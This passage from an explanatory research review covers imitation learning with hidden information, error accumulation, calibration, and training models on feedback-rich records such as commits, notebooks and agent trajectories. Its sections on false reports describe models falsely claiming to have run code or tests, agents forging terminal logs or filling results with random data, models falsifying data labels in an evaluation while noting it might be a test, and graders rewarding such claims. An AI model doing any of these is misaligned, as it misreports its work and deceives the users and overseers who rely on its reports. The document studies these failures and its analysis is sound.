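Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion and simulated it. In their simulation, an expert repeatedly picks one of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The imitator knows these probabilities but not which machine is best.

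Two imitators played three runs of twenty rounds each. One treated its own earlier picks as if the expert had made them, and in two of the runs it settled on a wrong machine. The other learned only from the payouts, and in all three runs it chose the best machine in most of the final rounds.

The first imitator gets stuck because it counts its own picks as the expert's. The expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 when that machine is the best as when another one is, and machine 3 is only a third as likely to fail to pay out when it is the best. So when the first imitator picks machine 3 and loses, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six and then divides them by three. The odds double, so even an unbroken series of losses would strengthen its choice. The second imitator leaves out the factor of six, so each loss cuts the odds to a third.

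Ortega and colleagues say that, for language models, the error is small when the rest of the context reveals the hidden information. If a user has pasted in the real test log, it hardly matters who wrote "all tests pass" underneath. The error can be large when the context doesn't reveal that information and the model can't find out more. They also warn against adding a model's output to its later training data, because the next model would learn the first one's delusions as facts about the world.

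### When the imitator can catch up

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) worked out when later observations let an imitator do as well as the expert. They distinguish off-policy learners, which study only recordings of the expert, from on-policy learners, which also act for themselves during training and learn from the situations their actions lead to. A model in pre-training learns off-policy, since its context is always the real text.

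They used a similar problem with five options, in which the learner receives a noisy signal after each choice. A signal that is wrong exactly half the time contains no information, so no method can find the right option. At the other noise levels, the on-policy learner eventually matched the expert. The off-policy learner succeeded at some levels and failed at others, sometimes with only a slight difference in noise between them. Where it failed, it picked an option at random and was still repeating it after 2,000 rounds, so it was right one time in five.

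Their theorem gives conditions for catching up. The observations must eventually reveal what the expert knew, the expert must be able to recover from any early mistake while losing at most H in performance, and the learner must be capable of the behaviour that the observations call for. An on-policy learner's long-run average shortfall is then at most ε × H, where ε is the error that remains late in its own attempts, because early mistakes stop affecting the average. For an off-policy learner, the corresponding bound adds up the errors from all rounds, and Swamy and colleagues proved that it can't be improved for some problems.

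In tests with simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed, a longer memory made the off-policy learner worse but not the on-policy one. When the off-policy learner could see the last five steps, it tended to repeat what it had just done.

A coding agent that can run its tests often meets these conditions, since a failed test gives information about the fault and the agent can still edit the file. A model that writes a chemistry paper in one go doesn't, because it receives no experimental results after writing the methods section. The yield is therefore as uncertain at the end of the paper as at the beginning, however long the discussion section is.

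### Do errors accumulate?

One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* set out an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that skill at predicting the next token of human text doesn't give a model the ability to write long texts. Each token the model samples moves the context slightly further from the human text it learned from, but the model keeps predicting as if people had written the whole context. In an analysis of a chess game, it may write that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake, so the model hasn't learned how to continue after one. It carries on as if the queen were gone, which leads to more mistakes and eventually to nonsensical moves.

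In the simplest version, each token has a small, independent chance of an error that the model can't undo. If that chance is 0.1%, a 1,000-token text has a 37% chance of having no such errors.

Other commenters disputed the assumption that errors can't be undone. One said that people also misread a chess position and start writing about the wrong move, then notice and correct the mistake, and that a model can do the same. The first commenter had tried this with ChatGPT in 2023. It almost never changed its answer when asked whether its move was legal, but it offered another move when told that the first was illegal. This suggests that outside feedback helped where self-correction didn't. Someone asked in a further reply whether the feedback had to come from a person or whether any contact with the external world would do.

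Another commenter doubted that a model's own output is the main source of unfamiliar text. People's prompts are unusual too, while the training makes the model's replies resemble ordinary text, so errors might become rarer as a reply goes on. The commenter proposed playing several games of chess in a row to see whether the model's moves got steadily worse.

Later results count against the simplest version. Meta's Code World Model was much more accurate when it reasoned for over a thousand tokens than when it answered immediately, which couldn't happen if each extra token only added risk. But errors do build up in some tasks. The same model lost its place in long programs, but recovered when Rahmani inserted the correct next line at each step.

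LeCun's problem should shrink as models improve, because a better model makes fewer slips and recovers from more of them. Ortega and colleagues describe a different problem, which they point out persists however powerful the model and however plentiful the data, because the expert had information that the model lacks. A model could write a chemistry paper with no slip in any sentence, and it would still have invented the yields.

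### What later training rewards

Kalai and colleagues argue that the training after pre-training, often done with reinforcement learning, should reduce false statements, but that the usual grading works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 60% sure of an answer, giving it earns an expected 0.6 points and "I don't know" earns none. Even at 5% confidence, guessing has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

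"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so "I don't know" scores better. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

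How training affects claims about test runs depends largely on what the grader looks at. A grader that only runs hidden tests on the finished code doesn't score the sentence "all tests pass", so the habit of writing it, learned in pre-training, can survive unchanged. A person or a model that reads the report may prefer a program whose author seems to have checked it, and would then reward the false sentence.

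Halstead and Westover describe such a case with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, which they gave a program and told to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. On such tasks, the model sometimes claimed to have done things it could not do, and its written reasoning often showed that the deception was intentional. One explanation they consider is that the grader in training saw the answer but not the reasoning, so a false claim to have followed the steps would earn the same reward as a true one.

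In the best-known measurement of how later training changes calibration, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations, which fits their bound.

But a model can become either more or less honest as it loses calibration. In the example with the tests, "all tests pass" follows 61.2% of programs in the training text. A model that has learned never to write the sentence without a real run gives it a probability of zero, while one that has learned to please a credulous grader might give it nearly 100%. Both have moved away from the training text, but only the second makes false claims. The first can still be perfectly calibrated about the code itself, by saying that the code has a 60% chance of being correct.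 Researchers therefore need to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Models failed this test in *SciPredict* when asked which experiments they could predict.

Later training can also change how much a model asserts. In a test with questions about people, OpenAI found that o3, a larger reasoning model, made more claims than its predecessor o1, including both more accurate claims and more false ones.

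### False reports from real systems

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported on conversations with a pre-release version of o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often wrote that it had run some, in one case on a laptop.

People disagreed about why models claim to have done things they haven't. In an online discussion, one user described how o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. The user argued that this claim would convince nobody and gain the model nothing, so it looked like a pre-trained model's habit of improvising details that would be normal for a human author. The user conceded that claiming to have a laptop might help a model if people believed it. Another participant thought reward training was the main cause, because a model would learn to claim effort if such claims impressed the language models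 that graded it. This participant allowed that habits from pre-training might partly explain some cases.

If the habit comes from pre-training, the model should show it before any reward training, and should invent useless details as readily as useful ones. If it comes from rewards, false claims should become more frequent during that training, especially where graders can't check them. The weekend example fits the pre-training explanation better, while the reasoning that Halstead and Westover found in o3-mini fits the reward explanation. Both causes could easily affect the same model.

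Newer models make fewer such claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading final reports, including false reports of completed actions or checks. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, which required a web search, Sol failed to mention that the search tool didn't work ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI changed both the pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the improvement which stage caused the problem.

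The system card also covers a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. In a simulated research project, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. At its earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34, so the falsified labels weren't just random slips. Apollo cautioned that the low rates aren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test.

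Nobody knows how common false claims are in everyday programming. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) sorts reported incidents with coding assistants and lists 86 in which the assistant claimed an action without evidence that it had performed it. In another 53, the assistant forged evidence such as terminal logs. There is no total to compare these counts to. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines the work of eight models but gives no overall rate of false claims, because nobody has audited most of the models' claims to have verified something. It also describes a case in which the tests ran on code that the agent had substituted for the original, so a true report that all tests pass would not show whether the original code works.

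Research agents can also make up results when an experiment fails. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes logs in which agents that hit an execution failure generate placeholder data and report as if the analysis had succeeded. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes Earth science agents that couldn't download a climate model's output, so they used a random-number generator to fill variables named like real model output. This is almost literally sampling a table of results. Another agent stated that an inland city lay about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but a reader couldn't have told that it came from the model's general knowledge rather than the data.

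But most unsupported numbers in agents' papers may have a different origin. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark on which nine AI agents each worked on fifteen open research problems and wrote a paper on each. A language model checked the 135 papers for integrity and passed only 21. That number depends heavily on the judge, since a second judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30.

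The researchers then checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, so the agents had results to consult and reported the wrong ones. This is a natural error for a next-token predictor, because a number already in its context is a likely continuation wherever a number of that kind belongs.

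Such errors are also harder to catch than invented numbers. An automatic check that looks for each reported value anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an agent made a number up.

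## Putting the feedback back into the data

A model trained on "all tests pass" only in finished text, without a test log, can't learn that the sentence depends on the log. Developers can change this by training on records that put the feedback before the text it shaped. In the earlier example of a renamed library function, a predictor of first drafts needed 8.6 extra bits for each finished program that used the new name. If the context contains the failed draft and the error message, the model can copy the new name from the message, and the extra loss on the program almost disappears.

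The bits have moved to another place. The new name is now a surprise in the error message, and a model that has to predict the message still incurs the loss there. For a draft D, its feedback F and the revision R, the uncertainty about the whole record is

H(D,F,R|C) = H(D|C) + H(F|C,D) + H(R|C,D,F).

The last term covers the rest of the finished text, mainly the author's response to the feedback. A model with the chemists' notebook in its context no longer has to predict the yield of 73, but it still has to predict whether the chemists accept that yield, repeat the reaction or try another catalyst. They made this decision with information that the model now has in its context, so it can learn to decide as they did instead of averaging over everything they might have seen. Real records provide only part of this information, because each kind leaves something out.

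### Commit histories and synthetic edits

Programmers save their changes as commits, usually with a short message explaining the purpose. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) describes how older training sets, such as The Stack, took only the latest version of each file, while newer ones include the history. A file with 30 edits can then appear 30 times, or 60 if the dataset stores each edit as a before-and-after pair. Standard deduplication misses this repetition because it compares the edits, which are all different.

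*Seed-Coder* (2025) turned 74 million commits into about 100 billion tokens of training data. The model gets the commit message, an outline of the project and five relevant files, and predicts which files change and how. A message such as "fix crash on empty list" gives the model some of the feedback, as summarized by the programmer. The data still lacks the crash report and any repairs the programmer tried and discarded before committing.

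A pull request is a proposed change to a project, often made up of several commits. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses pull requests in two forms, one with only the net change and one with the commits in order. If a programmer introduces a bug in the first commit and fixes it in the third, only the ordered form shows the bug.

Training on edit histories teaches models to keep track of changing files. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an Nvidia model on another 10 billion tokens each. Edit records made up half of the data for one copy and none for the other. The researchers then gave each copy a file's original text and its successive changes, and asked for the final version. The copy trained on edit records reproduced 29.8% of the files exactly, while the other reproduced 1.3%.

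*Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) presents LintSeq, a method that generates an edit history for a program that has none. LintSeq deletes lines from the finished program in steps, using a linter (a tool that checks source code for errors without running it) to find other lines that must be deleted with them. It then reverses the steps to get a series of insertions. It can produce many histories for one program.

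These histories show which parts of a program depend on each other, and according to the paper's title, training on them helps models write code. But every inserted line survives in the final program, so they contain none of the programmer's mistakes. The linter supplies some computable feedback, but it can't recover what the programmer learned by running the code.

### Notebooks, logs and reviews

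A Jupyter notebook contains text, pieces of code called cells, and each cell's output directly below it. Published notebooks therefore contain some of the computable feedback that ordinary source files lack. However, as *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) explains, rerunning a cell updates its output. If a programmer corrects a faulty cell and reruns it, the error message disappears from the saved file. The benchmark *Themisto* (2025) uses notebooks with an ordered record of every execution during development. Models have to predict the next cell a programmer ran, or the output of a cell.

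Singhal and colleagues added logs from automatic builds to their training data because pull requests don't show how the environment responded. Only a small part of this material pairs a log excerpt with a diagnosis. The rest can teach a model what error messages look like, but may not include the repairs that followed.

Some pull requests also contain reviews. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, includes the comments and reviews from four million pull requests in chronological order. In one example, a contributor to the website-building tool Parcel proposes reading a port number from the system's settings, someone suggests a different form, and a third person approves the change. A model trained on such records learns from the objection that led to a revision, but not from the private tests or conversations that also influenced it.

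Scientific papers could provide the same kind of record where journals publish the referees' reports, as they did for the 40 papers Stephen followed. With the report in its context, a model could predict a reference that only this referee would have requested. If the referee had asked for the reaction to be repeated, though, the report would contain the request but not the new yield.

### Trajectories recorded by agents

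Software can record every command an AI agent runs and everything the computer returns, which is much harder to do for a person. *daVinci-Dev* ran an agent on tasks from real pull requests and kept about 74,000 trajectories with genuine test results and error messages. Three quarters of them ended with some tests still failing. The researchers kept these as examples of realistic debugging, much as MLE-World's training data include failed runs.

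These trajectories contain feedback on a model's mistakes, not the original programmers' mistakes. They are also scarce, because each task needs a working copy of the project in which the agent can run the tests. The data set contains 3.1 billion tokens of trajectories, compared with 68.6 billion tokens of reconstructed pull requests.

The researchers used both kinds of data in mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned every model on the successful trajectories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The table gives the percentage solved by models with 32 and 72 billion parameters:

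| Data in mid-training | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Python pull requests and trajectories | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| All pull requests | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| All pull requests and trajectories | 56.1 | 58.5 |

The first row is the closest to training on finished code alone. Adding trajectories to the mid-training data raised the scores by 0.3 to 2.0 points. The gains are small partly because all the models, including those in the first row, were later fine-tuned on the successful trajectories.

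Singhal and colleagues found a larger effect with a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. After the same fine-tuning, it solved 59.7% of the problems without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training on whole projects, pull requests, edit histories and logs, and 63.5% when that data also included agents' trajectories. They also tested the model with six programs for connecting it to a computer. The average scores across these programs were 48.1%, 49.9% and 59.8%, in the same order, so most of the gain again came with the trajectories.

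Neither study shows how much of the gain comes from the feedback. Other models produced the trajectories, so the trained model may have improved just by copying their good working habits. To separate these effects, researchers would have to keep the agent's actions and remove only the responses to them.

*Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta, 2026) reports a small pilot that comes close to putting the feedback back into the data. The model had to predict an agent's next request to an online service. It got 56.9% of the requests exactly right when its context included the earlier requests and responses, compared with 39.2% without them. With them, it chose the wrong service in 12 cases instead of 102, but produced more requests in an unreadable format.

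The pilot had one run per condition, and the better condition used 25% more training tokens. Reddy B and colleagues also removed the earlier requests and responses from the weaker condition's test questions, so the difference between the conditions includes the benefit of seeing the feedback at test time as well as the benefit of training on it.

Two further studies suggest which parts of a trajectory matter. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), researchers masked half the turns in which an agent had inspected something relevant to its task, and the trained model's score fell from 20.6% to 17.6%. Masking the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1%. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) reports that models learned tool use better from trajectories that included trial runs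 and corrected mistakes than from flawless ones.

Trajectories can also be too long for a model's context, and cutting them may separate a repair from the error that prompted it. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), adding a second training stage with complete long trajectories raised the score on a web-research benchmark from 31.4% to 35.5%, with the total amount of training unchanged.

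### Should the model predict the feedback too?

Developers can keep feedback in the context but leave it out of the log loss, which they call masking. The choice matters even in a five-line trajectory. The losses in this one are invented:

| Line | Source | Content | Tokens | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | runs the tests | 6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Terminal | `NameError: name 'math' is not defined` | 15 | 6.0 |
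| 3 | Agent | adds `import math` and runs the tests again | 10 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Terminal | `5 passed` | 5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Agent | writes "All tests pass" | 4 | 0.4 |

With masking, only lines 1, 3 and 5 count toward the loss, which totals 2.0 bits over 20 tokens, or 0.10 bits per token. The model learns to add the import after this error message and to write "All tests pass" after a log that shows it. It incurs no loss for failing to predict the error.

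If lines 2 and 4 also count toward the loss, the total is 9.0 bits over 40 tokens, or 0.23 bits per token. The model can then lower its loss by detecting in advance that the file uses `math` without importing it. It learns to predict the environment as well as respond to it, so it is also a world model.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write both options as one formula:

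loss = (L_A + λ × L_O) / (N_A + λ × N_O).

L_A and L_O are the total losses on the agent's tokens and on the environment's output, N_A and N_O are the numbers of tokens in each, and λ sets how much the output counts. Masking the output corresponds to λ = 0, and counting all tokens equally corresponds to λ = 1.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is never to train on tokens the model didn't write. The rule makes sense for the part of reinforcement learning that rewards or punishes a whole attempt. If the attempt in the table had failed, unmasked training would have made the `NameError` less probable, even though the terminal did return it. Log loss avoids this problem because it always makes the real output more probable. But a model that has learned to produce terminal output could invent a line such as "5 passed" if the surrounding software doesn't stop it after each command.

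Experiments on masking give conflicting results. Singhal and colleagues trained one model with masking and one without, on 100 billion tokens each, and then fine-tuned both in the same way. The masked model solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems and the unmasked one 27.5%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that long, noisy outputs such as file listings took capacity away from learning the agent's actions. *daVinci-Dev* used no mask in mid-training and still reported gains from trajectories, but it didn't test the same training with a mask.

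Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 trajectories, changing only the mask, and then gave all versions the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of 89 command-line tasks that each version solved, averaged over single attempts or counting a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded:

| Model and training | After fine-tuning, one attempt | After reinforcement learning, one attempt | After reinforcement learning, 16 attempts |
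|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, output masked | 4.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, output scored | 4.4 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, output masked | 9.2 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, output scored | 7.9 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

Scoring the output gave no advantage right after fine-tuning, and the larger model did slightly worse. The benefits appeared only after reinforcement learning, and the larger model benefited only over several attempts. Singhal and colleagues compared their models before any reinforcement learning, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

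Zhang and colleagues also found that training on actions alone made the models worse at predicting terminal output than before. Scoring the output prevented this. It also left the models less certain about details such as file names and options, so repeated attempts covered more possibilities.

It isn't clear that the models benefited from learning what commands do. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the terminal output with output from other trajectories, the larger model's score after fine-tuning fell from 7.9% to 3.7%. But when they used unrelated system logs instead, the score stayed at 7.9%. They didn't continue either test through reinforcement learning, where the benefits had appeared.

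### Thoughts written after the fact

A model can also fill the gap by writing the reasoning that an author left out. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They gave OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini a passage and the text before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning that connected them. They then inserted these thoughts before the passage and trained a separate 1.1-billion-parameter model on the combined text.

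This model solved 25.4% of the problems in the MATH benchmark after training on mathematical web pages with thoughts added by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases and 5.7% after training on the original pages. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's greater knowledge, but Ruan and colleagues also had a model close in size to the trained one write its own thoughts, and it improved over at least three rounds of writing and retraining.

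The method suits mathematics because the missing steps follow from the text. In one problem, the task is to find the larger of two consecutive squares that differ by 35. The difference (n + 1)² − n² is 2n + 1, so n must be 17, and the answer is 18², or 324. The author may have reasoned differently, but a reader can check each invented step, and a model that learns the steps can use them on other problems.

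For a yield of 73%, the generator might write that the starting material reacts readily but that purification loses some of the product. If the paper had reported 41%, the generator could have written just as plausibly that a bulky group slows the reaction. The thought leads to the right number only because that number was already in the generator's input.

A model that learns from such thoughts has to write its own when it predicts a new paper, before it knows the yield. Its overall prediction is then an average over the thoughts it might write:

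P(yield | context) = Σ P(thought | context) × P(yield | thought, context).

If a model is equally likely to argue for each of ten yields, its arguments on average still give each one a 10% probability. But a reader who sees only one argument gets a confident case for a yield that is wrong nine times out of ten. Training on explanations whose writer already knew the answer could therefore make a model overconfident about measurements.

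Thinking can still help with the predictable part of a measurement. In the earlier example of a yield reported to one decimal place, that part was 2.3 of 8.7 bits. When the feedback can be computed, as with a program's output, invented reasoning could in principle supply all of it, but developers can usually run the program instead, as Meta did for its Code World Model.

### Learning from live test results

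A model that can run its own code can learn from the results, so it doesn't need a record of anyone else's. In Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues' *ECHO* (2026), models with access to a command line attempted each training task 16 times, and automatic tests scored each attempt 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning made the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. After 500 training steps, Qwen3-8B solved 54.9% of new tasks, up from 34.2%.

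The test results carry little information per attempt. During training, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, and at that rate a pass-or-fail result carries at most 0.61 bits. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, there is no better attempt to learn from. But failed attempts still contain many lines of real output.

Shrivastava and colleagues therefore added the log loss on terminal output, with a small weight, and the score rose further to 63.7%. They also measured how well the models predicted the output of commands that another model had run. On the same kind of task, the average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07 with the added term. Reinforcement learning on test results alone had made the model much better at the tasks but barely changed this loss, so an agent can get better at using feedback without getting better at predicting it.

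The added loss has to stay small. At four times the chosen weight, some models collapsed into actions whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The gain may also depend on the model's earlier training. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to their 8-billion-parameter model after masked fine-tuning, it scored 9.6% on single attempts, compared with 12.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

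### When each answer takes twelve hours

Sixteen attempts in each of 500 training steps make at least 8,000. A computer can run many short programs in parallel. But if every attempt were a twelve-hour reaction like the one in the invented chemistry paper, 8,000 of them would take eleven years in a single flask. A hundred flasks would shorten this to 40 days, but someone would still have to pay for the chemicals and measure every product. Yields also vary between runs, so confirming a small improvement might take several measurements.

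Developers could try to replace the slow environment with a predicted one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey text world models, which are given a situation and a possible action and return a description of what happens next. They recommend writing the world model as a program if code can express the rules, as in a board game. Otherwise a language model can make the prediction, preferably after training on real trajectories.

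The survey describes models that predict the next step correctly about 99% of the time in simple text-based games. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, only about 61% of 50-step sequences would be error-free. For these games, more data stops helping at around 20,000 trajectories, while models of online tools were still improving at 160,000. Li and colleagues warn that an almost perfect prediction can omit the one detail that matters for the next decision, such as the product a shopper was looking for.

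The survey's physical environments are mostly households, games and disaster scenes, where common sense or a simulation provides the rules. For an untested reaction, a language model can draw only on what it has already learned about chemistry. Training an agent on the model's predictions could also reward the agent for finding the model's mistakes, as happened when GPT-6 Sol graded proposals for training language models. Lin and colleagues' remedy was to run some of the highest-rated proposals. A laboratory could do the same, but it would still have to carry out the reactions to measure their yields.
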